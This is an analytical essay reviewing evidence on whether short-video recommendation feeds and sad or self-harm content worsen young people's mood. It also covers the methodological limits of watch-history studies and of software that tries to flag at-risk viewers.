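The change is +3 after the watched video and averages −1 after a skipped one, so it seems to take three skips to undo one watch, even though the feed never reacted to anything.

The average rise per watched video was three times the average fall per skipped video because there were three skips for every watch. Whenever two mental-health videos appear within 50 places of each other, the earlier one gains a point and the later one loses a point. Over a whole watch history, these gains and losses cancel out, apart from small effects at the beginning and end, so the average rise divided by the average fall must equal the number of skips per watch.

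On this reading, the *Post*'s figures could mean only that people watched about 31% of mental-health videos to the end, compared with 43% of videos about cats or politics, perhaps because mental-health videos are longer or people tire of them sooner. The match would not be exact if the *Post* used a more refined method than its short note describes, such as leaving partly watched videos out of both groups or averaging within each user first. But without more detail, the published figures can't support the claim about stickiness. A better test would take people whose previous 50 videos were similar and compare only what came next after they watched or skipped a video.

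TikTok spokesperson Mahsau Cullinane called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The article doesn't quote Cullinane naming a specific fault. TikTok could settle the matter with its own data, since it knows which videos it ranked highly for each user and how the ranking changed after each skip.

Another result from the same analysis avoids the cancellation problem because it involves two topics. People were more likely to encounter mental-health videos after watching clips about romantic relationships. This is only a hint that a feed can move from one sad subject to another, a question the tests with artificial accounts left open. Someone going through a breakup might watch relationship videos first and look for mental-health videos a few days later, even if TikTok hadn't recommended them.

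The histories also include the heavily personalised feed of Amy Russell, a 35-year-old who had watched ADHD videos for two years. She told the *Post* that she could no longer get them off her feed. About one in 11 of her videos concerned mental health over the period the *Post* examined. That is far below the 45% that the most engaged UCLA accounts received, but the two studies labelled videos differently, and Russell was by then trying to avoid ADHD videos. The *Post*'s mental health category also includes ADHD and autism, so a video in it may have nothing to do with low mood.

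One in 11 may not sound like much. For someone who swipes through 200 videos in an evening, it would be about 18.

### Comfort at one time, distress at another

Interviews are better than watch histories at showing why people want such videos at first and later want them gone. In *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the United Kingdom. They asked participants to bring screenshots from their TikTok For You or Instagram Explore pages to discuss.

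One participant had found self-harm content validating at 13, but in hindsight thought it had been harmful, and found it triggering when it kept appearing years later. Some participants said their feeds kept suggesting content about self-harm or eating disorders after they had recovered. Others described supportive trends that gradually shifted towards more graphic material as they interacted with them.

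A 17-year-old said that when she was in a worse state of mind, she found videos about hating yourself relatable, so she was more likely to interact with them and then received more. In a happier state, she might have scrolled past. This is close to the loop that researchers worry about, but in her account the low mood came before the videos.

An 18-year-old gave an even clearer example of a system misreading a response, though on a different subject. He commented on homophobic videos to object to them, and TikTok showed him more videos with the same hashtags. Similarly, someone who has recovered from self-harm might stop on a video because it is upsetting, and the feed might then show them more.

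TikTok users described much the same experience in earlier interviews. In *I See Me Here*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2023) found that users valued the mental-health content and community in their feeds, but also saw harmful content that they felt they could not escape. In a University of Minnesota news release, the researchers say that helpful content can become distressing when the feed keeps supplying more of it, and that participants thought the "Not interested" button made no difference.

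People with eating disorders describe a similar drift. In one set of interviews that Griffiths and colleagues review, young people said their exposure escalated quickly after very little engagement, and that recovery videos sometimes came before more harmful ones. The researchers named one theme "From Helpful to Unhelpful".

Mental-health videos also help some people. For *Exploring How Youth Use TikTok for Mental Health Information in British Columbia* (2024), Turuba, Cormier and colleagues interviewed 21 people aged 13 to 24. Many felt less alone after watching others talk about their symptoms and treatment, and some then tried coping strategies or saw a professional. The study also found that repeated exposure to distressing content could do harm. One participant pointed out that someone who needs support but doesn't engage with mental-health videos may never see any.

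None of these interviews can show how common the experience is. Winstone and colleagues recruited partly through mental-health networks, and Turuba and colleagues chose people who already used TikTok for mental-health information. Participants also could not check whether their feeds were slow to change or whether they mostly noticed the videos they no longer wanted. But people in different countries and several separate studies describe the same problem, so it is probably not limited to a few unusual feeds.

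### Who started the loop?

Suppose that a study finds twice as many sad videos in the feeds of people with depressive symptoms as in other people's feeds. At least three different histories could produce that result:

- The feed showed some people sad videos, perhaps by chance, and their mood fell as they watched more of them.
- Some people already felt low and watched sad videos for longer, and the feed adapted.
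- Something else, such as a breakup or bullying, lowered people's mood and separately gave them a reason to watch videos about it.

These can also happen together. A breakup might make someone feel low and watch breakup videos, and the feed might then recommend enough of them to prolong the low mood. Measuring symptoms and feed content only once can't distinguish between these cases.

Bear and colleagues adjusted for bullying and loneliness, which accounts for some versions of the third history, but they measured everything at the same time and say they cannot determine the direction. Leung's team recorded the feeds directly, but months or years of viewing had already shaped those feeds. Comparing them with feeds from new accounts shows what personalisation had changed, but not whether the participant was depressed before the change.

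Following people over time should help, but the results can still be hard to interpret. Griffiths and colleagues describe a nine-week study of disordered eating in 252 female undergraduates. Those with more disordered eating at the start engaged more with restrictive dieting content later, and both increased over time. The analysis did not separate differences between people from changes within each person, so it cannot establish that symptoms drove viewing. Some students may have had worse symptoms and watched more of this content throughout, without either affecting the other.

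Another study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and separated the two. It found no effect of TikTok use on later body image, or of body image on later TikTok use. However, Griffiths and colleagues consider the study far too small to detect changes within individuals. It also relied on the girls' own reports of how much they used TikTok, which would not show differences in what they watched.

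Donated watch histories could improve on both designs because they record when each video appeared. If researchers also asked people about their mood every few days, they could see whether sad videos became more common before or after a person's mood fell. Even that order could mislead, since people may start choosing sadder videos before they would report feeling worse. Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok’s Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health* describes a team that is now studying TikTok data from adolescents. Experiments can separate cause from choice more directly. MIT News' *Browsing negative content online makes mental health struggles worse* describes a set of web-browsing studies that found effects in both directions.

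## Does the content lower mood, or does low mood choose the content?

Low mood probably both results from the content and leads people to choose it, although almost none of the evidence comes from video feeds. In the best experiment, people who read negative web pages felt worse right afterwards and then chose more negative pages themselves. But the effects in ordinary browsing were small and would not produce a downward spiral on their own. Surveys suggest that seeing self-harm content may raise the risk of self-harm, but they cannot rule out that people already at risk see more of it.

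### What would separate the explanations

Researchers cannot tell from a single survey whether sad videos lowered people's mood, low mood led them to the videos, both happened, or something else, such as bullying, caused both the low mood and the viewing. They can tell from an experiment, because they can change one and see whether the other changes.

| Explanation | If researchers change only the videos | If researchers change only the mood |
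|---|---|---|
| Content lowers mood | Mood changes | Viewing stays the same |
| Low mood selects content | Mood stays the same | Viewing changes |
| Both | Mood changes | Viewing changes |
| Something else drives both | Mood stays the same | Viewing stays the same |

The answer affects what a safeguard could achieve. If sad videos lower mood, showing fewer of them should help. If people watch sad videos because their mood is already low, showing fewer will make their feed more cheerful but won't make them feel better. And if bullying explains both a teenager's mood and what they watch, stopping the bullying would do more than changing the feed.

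### An experiment with web pages

Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested both directions in studies with 1,145 people in total. In the first, observational studies, 287 adults browsed the web for 20 minutes a day over five days, and another 447 browsed for 30 minutes on a single day. Participants then shared their browsing histories, and the researchers used a word list to score how negative the text on each page was.

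People who read more negative pages had slightly more symptoms of poor mental health. The correlations were 0.13 and 0.14, so negative browsing accounted for less than 2% of the differences in symptoms between people. The link was no stronger for anxiety and depression than for social withdrawal or compulsive behaviour. Positive text had no consistent link with symptoms.

Many participants also rated their mood just before and just after browsing. Those who started one standard deviation lower in mood read pages that were 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations more negative. Those who read pages one standard deviation more negative ended up 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations lower in mood, after adjusting for their starting mood.

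For the experiment, Kelly and Sharot recruited another 102 people and gave each of them two web pages to read. For 55 people, the pages came from a set of six with very negative wording, and for the other 47 they came from a set of six neutral pages. The people who read negative pages reported lower mood afterwards, with a standardised coefficient of −0.50. The type of page explained about 15% of the variation in mood that age, gender and starting mood did not. (The group averages printed in the paper point the other way, but they contradict both the coefficient and the text, so they are probably swapped.)

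Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. Those who had read the negative pages chose pages about 0.44 standard deviations more negative than the neutral group's.

This is good evidence that negative text can lower mood for a few minutes, although some participants may have guessed how the researchers expected them to feel. The evidence that low mood leads people to choose negative content is weaker, because the researchers changed only the pages and not mood separately. Someone who has just read about a disaster may look it up out of curiosity rather than because of low mood. A better test would lower people's mood with something unrelated, such as music, and then record what they read.

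Kelly and Sharot also tested whether people would avoid negative pages if they knew beforehand how the pages might make them feel. They asked 109 people to choose among three real Google results for the same query. About half saw a label next to each result, on a scale from "feel better" to "feel worse", and they chose fewer negative pages than the others. The difference was barely statistically significant.

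In a follow-up, all 200 participants saw the labels, and they reported better mood after visiting pages with more positive ones. The paper concludes that labels can improve mood, but the follow-up had no comparison group without labels to support this. Participants might also have reported better mood because the labels led them to expect it.

It is unclear how well these findings apply to feeds. A web user sees a title before deciding whether to click, while a TikTok video is already playing when the viewer first sees it. The researchers scored only text and did not cover password-protected sites, such as social media. They also scored words without considering context, so a hopeful story about recovering from depression could have counted as negative.

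### How strong is the loop?

Kelly and Sharot describe a self-reinforcing loop between mood and browsing. Their own figures give a rough idea of its strength.

Take the larger observational study. A person whose mood falls by one standard deviation would read pages about 0.097 standard deviations more negative. Reading one standard deviation more negative text went with a fall in mood of 0.093, so the extra negativity would lower mood by:

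0.097 × 0.093 ≈ 0.009 standard deviations

The next time round, the loop would add less than a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation to the fall in mood. In total, it would make the original fall about 1% worse and then stop.

The true effects are probably larger than this, because using one short session and a crude word count makes any real relationship look weaker. But for a spiral, each round would have to lower mood at least as much as the one before. Even if both effects were five times as large, each round would add only about a quarter as much as the one before, and the total fall in mood would level off at about 1.3 times the original fall.

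A recommender system also responds to the viewer, which could make the loop between mood and content stronger than when people choose content themselves. In the UCLA audit, lingering on mental-health videos more than doubled their share of the feed. A low mood might make someone linger slightly longer on sad videos, and the system might then show them many more. Kelly and Sharot suggest that algorithms might perpetuate a mood in this way, but they did not test it. Nobody has measured all the steps together for a video feed.

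### Why someone in a low mood might choose sad material

Kelly and Sharot refer to earlier evidence that people with depression tend to engage with things that keep them sad. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (2015), Millgram, Joormann and colleagues let people choose pictures to look at and music to listen to. People with clinical depression were more likely than others to choose sad ones. When the researchers taught participants to reinterpret what they saw, the depressed group was also more likely to use the technique in ways that would maintain or deepen their sadness. One reading is that some depressed people want to feel sad, perhaps because the feeling is familiar.

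Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?*, also found that depressed people preferred sad music, but the participants tended to say they chose it because it was calming or soothing. The preference seemed to have more to do with the music's low energy than with a wish to feel worse.

If people want calm, a platform could offer slow, gentle videos without a hopeless message, and viewers would lose little. If they want to see their own situation reflected, as some teenagers Winstone and colleagues interviewed did, a video of rain on a window will not replace one of someone talking about being lonely. A system that records only watch time cannot distinguish these motives.

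The experiments compared depressed and non-depressed people without changing anyone's mood, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affect their taste in music. Choosing a sad song also doesn't show that the song made anything worse.

### Does seeing self-harm content lead to self-harm?

Researchers have studied this question for longer in news and film than in feeds. The "Werther effect" is a rise in suicidal behaviour among vulnerable people after sensational or overly detailed coverage of a suicide. In the "Papageno effect", stories about people getting through a crisis make such behaviour less likely. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* (Picardo, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) notes that much research links media coverage to rises in suicide rates, but that the link may not be causal.

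The main early study of social media, *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (Arendt, Scherr and Romer, 2019), surveyed a panel of Americans aged 18 to 29 about what they had seen on Instagram. According to Penn Today, the surveys took place a month apart, in May and June 2018. Of the 1,000 people who answered the first survey, 729 answered the second.

About 43% of the 729 participants had seen self-harm content on Instagram. Those who had were more likely to report suicidal thoughts, self-harm and emotional disturbance, even after the researchers accounted for similar content from other sources. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Images of Self-Harm on Instagram Can Lead to Similar Behavior* reports that 80% of those who had seen such posts said they had found them by accident, and 59% said the posts had disturbed them.

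Asking people twice is better than asking them once, because events in June can't explain what a person saw in May. But a person who was struggling in April might have seen more self-harm content in May and been more likely to self-harm in June, even if the posts made no difference. The high share of accidental exposure counts against the idea that most people went looking for the posts, though Instagram may still have suggested them because of what those people had viewed before.

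The sample is another problem. The participants were volunteers, over 80% were women, and 27% dropped out between the surveys. They also appear to be the same people as in *Investigating harmful and helpful effects of watching season 2*, which describes a panel of 729 Americans of the same age who had access to Netflix. That panel answered questions shortly before and a month after the release of a new season of a drama about a teenager's suicide. If so, some participants probably watched the drama between the two surveys. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem, but a month without such a release would have been a better test.

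The researchers were fairly cautious about their findings. Daniel Romer said the posts reach vulnerable young people and may play a role in self-harm, whether or not they instigate it on their own. Florian Arendt told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that less graphic posts might help the people who post them, or others in distress.

Later reviews have not settled the question. Picardo and colleagues found ten studies of self-harm content on Instagram. The panel study was the only one to examine whether exposure was linked to self-harm offline, and they concluded that it could not support causal claims. They also cite a suggestion that findings depend partly on method, with interview studies tending to report more benefits of the internet for people who self-harm and quantitative studies tending to report more harm.

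*Social Media and Suicide Risk in Youth* (2024), a later review, lists several problems with the field's methods. Its own scope shows one difficulty. It counts texting and gaming as social media alongside video, and an average across all of these reveals little about the effect of a stream of sad videos.

Bear and colleagues, who ran the large English school survey, are more willing to infer harm. They cite longitudinal and experimental studies suggesting that repeated exposure to self-harm content may raise the short-term risk of self-injurious thoughts and behaviour, especially among young people. They see little reason to think it is less influential online than in traditional media, where the evidence is better established. But they also point out that apparent contagion may partly be selection. People who self-harm may seek out others who do, and an algorithm may then show them more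 of the same material. If two friends both start to self-harm, one may have influenced the other, or they may have become friends because they were already unhappy in similar ways.

I think graphic self-harm content probably harms some vulnerable viewers. Several kinds of evidence support this, though all are imperfect, and the consequences of being wrong would be serious. The case is much weaker for ordinary videos about sadness or loneliness, because most of the contagion research doesn't study them.

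### Heavy use is a different question

Duan and colleagues published a much larger study in *JAMA Pediatrics* on 23 November 2026. *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026), an article by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, summarises the results. The researchers followed 10,048 people aged 10 to 18 in southern China and surveyed them once a year from 2022 to 2024. They recorded how long participants watched short videos and whether they showed signs of addictive use, such as finding it hard to stop.

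At the first survey, 10.2% of participants reported both long viewing and addictive use. For each extra annual survey in which a participant reported both, the relative risk was higher by:

- 63% for a suicide attempt
- 47% for emotional difficulties
- 33% for self-injury
- 26% for suicidal thoughts

These are relative increases from a low base. About 4% of all participants reported a suicide attempt.

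The study measures a pattern of use, not what people watch. Someone who watches four hours of football a day would get the same score for viewing time as someone who watches four hours of videos about self-hatred. The results therefore can't show whether sad videos are worse than other videos.

Observational studies of short-form video use leave the direction of cause open. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of short form video use*, Nick Ballou of Imperial College London points out that people with depression are more likely to overestimate how much they use their devices. He adds that addiction questionnaires often ask whether people watch videos to relieve feelings such as guilt or depression. People who feel low will tend to score higher on these questionnaires, so it is not surprising that the scores predict suicidal thoughts. Joaquim Raduà, a psychiatrist,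 notes that a teenager might start watching compulsively because they feel unwell, or that a difficult family situation could cause both.

Some participants went from both patterns to neither. Compared with participants who had never reported either, they no longer had a statistically significant excess of suicide-related outcomes or self-injury, but their risk of emotional difficulties was still 63% higher. The videos may have done lasting harm, or these young people may have had difficulties before they started watching so much.

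The findings of other large studies also concern use rather than what was in the feed. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025), an American study, linked addictive use of phones, social media and video games to suicidal behaviour, but found no link with total screen time at the start of the study. epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 153 longitudinal studies that found a consistent link between more social media use and depression. That link was strongest in early adolescence and where children or parents had estimated the use themselves, which is where Ballou's concern applies most.

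### The amplification paradox

Audits with automated accounts found that YouTube's recommendations led to increasingly extreme political videos. Yet most people watch little extreme content, and studies of real viewing records found that people mostly reached such videos in other ways, for example through links on other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) call this mismatch the amplification paradox.

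The paper offers an explanation based on a simulation of 600 users, from far left to far right, and 600 videos on five political topics. Each user has a fixed "utility" for every video, meaning how much it appeals to them, and the two extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few users. The recommender offers each user 20 videos at a time, chosen from what the ten users with the most similar histories have watched.

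When simulated users picked at random from the list, as many audit accounts do, they drifted towards extreme topics. For those who started with one far-right video, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users picked videos in proportion to their appeal, extreme topics did not come to dominate, because most users didn't choose them and the system learned from those choices.

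The paper judges amplification against what users would watch if they could choose freely from the whole catalogue:

relative utility of a topic = total appeal of its videos ÷ total appeal of all videos

A system amplifies a topic for a user only if the user watches more of it than this share. By that standard, the simulated system reduced viewing of extreme videos on average. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present the model as an "existence proof". It shows that a simple mechanism could produce the paradox, but not that this mechanism explains the paradox on YouTube.

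The argument is a fair warning about audits that follow recommendations blindly, but it applies less well to the UCLA audit, where the engaged accounts behaved as if they had a preference. The passive accounts came closest to following recommendations blindly, and the share of mental-health videos in their feeds fell after the first day.

Self-harm content in feeds is probably less of a concern for people who are not in a low mood. Most will presumably swipe past a self-harm video, and the system will then be unlikely to show them more.

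For someone whose mood is shaping their choices, the argument is much less comforting, because the model assumes that tastes never change. Suppose that 10% of available videos are sad. In an ordinary mood, a viewer finds a sad video half as appealing as any other. The relative utility of sad videos is then:

(10 × 0.5) ÷ (10 × 0.5 + 90 × 1) = 5.3%

After a breakup, the same viewer finds sad videos three times as appealing as others:

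(10 × 3) ÷ (10 × 3 + 90 × 1) = 25%

If a quarter of what this person watches is now sad, that is nearly five times the usual share, but it doesn't count as amplification under the paper's definition because the system has only matched the person's taste. However, if the sad videos are also keeping the person's mood low, the feed has helped create that taste.

Now suppose the viewer recovers but a quarter of the videos in the feed are still sad. Even if the viewer goes back to finding sad videos half as appealing as other videos, they would make up about 14% of what the viewer watches, compared with the 5.3% the viewer would choose freely. The paper's definition does count this as amplification. Some of the people Winstone and colleagues interviewed described being in this situation after they recovered.

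Two other features of the model fit short videos poorly. Its users see a list of 20 videos and choose one, so they can avoid a video before it has any effect, while a TikTok user has to see at least the start of each video to reject it. The extreme topics in the model are also niche, unlike videos about heartbreak or loneliness.

A more basic problem with using appeal as the benchmark is that people can want content that makes them feel worse or sad content that helps them. Researchers can't use the simulation or a watch history to distinguish these cases without some measure of how people feel afterwards.

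### The missing experiment

Researchers could answer the question by recruiting people with low mood, randomly varying how much sad content their feeds contain, and measuring their mood over several weeks. None of the studies described here did this. The EEG study compared students' own feeds with those of new accounts, but used only one set of videos from each.

The closest precedent is an experiment that Facebook ran in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, report that the company hid some positive or some negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative words in their own posts. The changes were about a tenth of a percentage point or less. The researchers counted words rather than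 asking people how they felt, and they did not single out vulnerable users.

Experiments that only reduce social media use don't isolate the effect of sad content. In *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms*, Xiao (2026) reports that anxiety and low mood improved in vulnerable young adults who cut back. Cutting back means fewer sad videos, but also fewer cheerful ones, arguments, messages and late nights, so these experiments can't show which of these changes mattered.

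A better design would change the content of the feed and leave viewing time alone. One group would keep its usual feed. Another would get the same feed with sad videos spaced out and capped, and those removed would be replaced by others the system expected the viewer to like. Participants would rate their mood a few times a day, and the researchers would record every video shown. The study could then test whether the content affects mood by comparing mood between the groups, and whether mood affects viewing by checking if people in each group spent longer on sad videos just after their mood fell.

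A study comparing two groups would need roughly 1,570 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in mood, about the size of the associations in Kelly and Sharot's larger browsing study. Repeated mood ratings could reduce this number. Suicide attempts are too rare for a study of this size to reveal much about them, so researchers would have to measure mood and perhaps suicidal thoughts instead.

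*Social media use and age limits for children and adolescents* (2026), a list of research priorities from Ireland's National Suicide Research Foundation, recommends several of the same things: studying what content people see, testing how exposure to self-harm content might affect mental health, and relying less on people's memories of their own use.

The most informative version of the experiment would also show some vulnerable people more depressive content than usual. That would be very hard to justify, because the researchers suspect such content is harmful. Reducing it is easier to defend, but a filter might remove videos in which people with similar problems support each other, and a participant who relied on them could end up worse off.

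Getting consent is also difficult. Facebook relied on its general terms of use instead of asking participants for specific permission, and the journal that published the study later added an expression of concern. Informed consent requires telling people that their feed may change, which could affect how they rate their mood. As a compromise, researchers could tell everyone that the study varies the mix of videos, without saying which version they have, and explain fully at the end. For under-18s, researchers would normally also need a parent's permission, which could exclude teenagers who have not told their parents how they feel.

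The researchers would also have to decide in advance what to do if a participant reported suicidal thoughts. They would have to offer help, whichever feed the participant had, even though the help might improve the participant's mood and make the effect of the feed harder to see.

A platform could run the feed side of the experiment more easily than anyone else, since it controls the ranking and already compares versions of its product, as TikTok does with its holdout groups. But it normally measures only what people watch. To learn how they feel, it would have to ask some of its most vulnerable users about their mental health, and people might reasonably want an independent body to hold the answers.

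## Can a watch history show that a viewer is at risk?

A watch history is not reliable enough to identify individual viewers who are at risk. In the most relevant recent study, a model trained on people's own reports of suicidal thoughts could partly predict the same people's later reports, but it did no better than guessing for people outside its training data. Software is better at recognising what a video is about, although it still confuses helpful videos with harmful ones. Because most viewers are not at risk, even a fairly accurate detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

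### Labelling videos and judging viewers

Software can succeed at labelling videos and still fail at judging the people who watch them.

| | Labelling a video | Inferring a viewer's state |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Captions, hashtags, on-screen text, speech, images | Videos watched, watch time, replays, searches, time of day, changes from the person's usual pattern |
| Model | A classifier that learns from videos people have labelled, or follows written criteria | A model that learns from the records of people whose symptoms researchers have measured |
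| Output | "Probably about self-harm" | "Probably depressed" |
| Check | People watch the video | The viewer answers a questionnaire or sees a clinician |

Researchers often classify videos first, then use those labels to assess viewers. In *Assessing Viewer's Mental Health by Detecting Depression in YouTube Videos*, Sharma and Dey (2020) trained a classifier to identify depressive videos from their transcripts, then proposed checking a person's history for a high frequency of them. The classifier was 83% accurate at labeling videos, but this does not show how often the system would be right about a viewer.

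Captions alone are a poor basis for labelling videos. The F1 score of Jamie and colleagues' labeller fell from 77% to 36% when it had only captions and hashtags. Much of a short video's meaning is in the speech, the text on screen or the speaker's face, and these can conflict, as when someone smiles while describing a terrible week. *Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video* (2026) used captions, speech transcripts and facial expressions to predict how many views TikTok mental-health videos received. Videos with happy or neutral faces tended to get more views, while the sentiment of the words had no clear relationship with views, so facial expressions seem to carry information that the words do not.

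Labellers can also do worse on everyday material than on the images they learned from. In *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) used a model that rates how negative or positive an image looks. It reached 87% accuracy on standard test images, but its agreement with people's ratings of phone screenshots was only 0.40, where 1 would be perfect.

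### What behaviour adds

Outside researchers usually know less about a person's viewing than the platform does. For example, a downloaded YouTube history does not show whether the person finished a video, as Choi, Pyun and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the relationship between YouTube video characteristics and a viewer's mental health*. Platforms might therefore be able to identify at-risk viewers more accurately than the published studies have.

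Time of day is one plausible signal, because depression often disturbs sleep. *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (Wang, Marchese and colleagues, 2026) tracked the phone and computer use of 1,146 German adults for six months, with a monthly depression questionnaire. People with persistently high scores did 15% of their phone activity between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 11% for people with persistently low scores. Their phone sessions were also longer, at about 55 minutes compared with 42.

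These differences are real but small. If you picked one person from each group and guessed that the one with more night-time use had worse symptoms, you would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions. All the behavioural measures together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in symptoms. The study did not record what people watched or test prediction.

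Another approach compares people with themselves. Kelly and colleagues took a screenshot every five seconds while 145 adults used their phones, for up to a year, and asked about depression every two weeks. People who generally saw more negative content than others were no more depressed. But when a person saw more negative content than usual for them, their next depression score tended to be higher, especially if the content was also calm rather than exciting.

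This suggests that a system should look for changes, but the changes did not mean the same thing for everyone. The average effect was −0.36, so more positive content went with slightly lower scores on a 60-point scale. The effect's standard deviation between people was 1.74, almost five times as large. If the effects follow a bell curve, which is an assumption of this type of model, the link ran the other way for about 42% of people. A rule that treated more negative content on screen as a warning would then be backwards for them.

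### Predicting depression from YouTube and Google histories

The closest test of a real watch history comes from Zhang, Acharyya and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Individuals with Depressive Disorder from Personal Google Search and YouTube History*. They collected the histories of 212 students at one American college and measured depression with a standard questionnaire in face-to-face interviews. The method had four steps:

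1. A language model converted each search and video title into numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers grouped these into ten topics.
2. For each student, they estimated how activity in one topic raised the chance of activity in another soon afterwards.
3. For each topic, they divided how strongly earlier activity triggered it by how strongly it triggered later activity.
4. A classifier used these ten ratios to separate depressed students from the others.

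Step 2 used a Hawkes process, a model of events that trigger further events:

current rate of a topic = its baseline rate + a boost from each earlier search or video, which fades over time

The ratios gave an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline rates alone gave 0.74, so how students moved between topics seemed to reveal more than how much they looked at each one.

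Zhang and colleagues rightly tested the classifier on students it had not learned from. However, they tried 600 combinations of settings and reported the best, and they used the same students to choose the settings and measure the result. With only 212 people, some combinations would look good by luck. They also had no sample from anywhere else, and 47% of the students counted as depressed, far more than in most populations.

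*The Relationships of Deteriorating Depression and Anxiety With Longitudinal Behavioral Changes* used a stricter procedure to predict changes in symptoms during the COVID-19 pandemic, but with only 49 people. It tested its predictions on each person in turn, using only the other 48 to choose the settings. It also found that a rise in visits to adult content was associated with worsening depression. Wang and colleagues found something similar on phones, but on desktop computers less adult content was associated with worse physical symptoms, such as fatigue. A detector trained on data from one device could therefore make errors on data from the other.

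Choi and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they suggest using YouTube videos to monitor viewers' mental health. They studied 37 young adults in South Korea and found that those with more symptoms of depression watched more violent videos. They also report in the abstract that these participants watched darker-looking videos, but that result was not statistically significant. They looked for associations and did not try to predict who was depressed.

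### New people are much harder

Researchers can test a model on later records from the people it was trained on, or on people it has never seen. The second test is usually harder, because a model can learn habits that identify a person. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with EEG-like recordings from 30 people. Accuracy was 97% when each person's recordings were split between the training and test data, and 26 percentage points lower when the test person was new.

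Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues ran both tests in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (2026). They analysed phone screenshots from 70 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Up to six times a day for 28 days, the participants reported whether they were having suicidal thoughts at that moment. The researchers then tested whether models could predict each answer from the previous two hours of screenshots.

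| What the model used | AUC, same people later | AUC, new people |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots as images | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Text only | 0.79 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| Time and amount of phone use | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Even the AUC of 0.83 overstates how well the model could tell when a given person was having suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replaced each prediction with that person's average prediction, which removed all information about timing, the AUC rose to 0.86. So the model was mostly distinguishing people who often reported suicidal thoughts from people who rarely did. The typical AUC within one person was 0.70, among the 39 people whose answers varied enough to calculate it. Assuming that people would keep answering as they had before might have worked nearly as well overall as the model did.

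To copy this, a platform would need viewers to answer questions about suicidal thoughts for about three weeks. By then, they would have told the platform much of what it wanted to infer. The screenshots also included private messages and everything else on the phone, far more than a watch history contains.

The model's failure with new people may mean that signs of risk differ greatly from person to person, or that the model needed more than about 35 people to learn from. A simple search for crisis-related words did slightly better than the model with new people, with an AUC of 0.62. Everyone in the study had recently been suicidal, so it did not test whether a model can pick out vulnerable people from the general public, which could be easier.

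Similar problems affect other attempts to infer depression from phones. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study in which location data predicted depression much less well in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students. This is a reason to doubt that Zhang and colleagues' college result would hold elsewhere.

Predicting much simpler things from viewing is also hard. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) tried to predict whether TikTok users would watch at least a tenth of a recommended video, and was right at most 70% of the time. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found that viewing time alone was not enough to predict how addicted someone was to TikTok.

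### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 viewers, of whom 5% are at risk. Its detector flags 80% of the viewers at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 90% of the others (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 95,000 | 135,000 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

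Only 40,000 of the 135,000 flags, or about 30%, are correct. There are 19 times as many viewers who are not at risk as viewers who are, so a small error rate in the larger group produces more flags than a high success rate in the smaller one. The flag is still informative, because a flagged viewer is six times as likely to be at risk as the average viewer.

This detector is also better than the one Zhang and colleagues tested, which found 82% of the depressed students and cleared 79% of the others. At those rates, only about 17% of flags would be right.

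Whether 30% is good enough depends on how the platform responds to a flag. There are about 2.4 wrong flags for every right one, so a response does more good than harm only if it helps each person at risk more than 2.4 times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. Showing fewer sad videos in a row could meet that standard. Most of the 95,000 people flagged by mistake would get a slightly more varied feed and might never notice, although some would lose videos they found comforting. The benefit to the 40,000 at risk is uncertain, but it would not have to be large to outweigh that harm.

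Alerting a parent or emergency contact is very different because it would falsely warn 95,000 families that someone might be in danger, and could expose private viewing or discourage people from looking for support. For 90% of alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.5%.

Sharma and Dey warn that a false positive can itself cause anxiety, and propose checking the result with a depression questionnaire. Suppose everyone flagged completed one, and it was as accurate as the detector but its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's. It would confirm the flags of 32,000 people who are at risk and 9,500 who are not, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two steps together would miss 18,000 of the 50,000 people at risk, and in practice many people would ignore the questionnaire.

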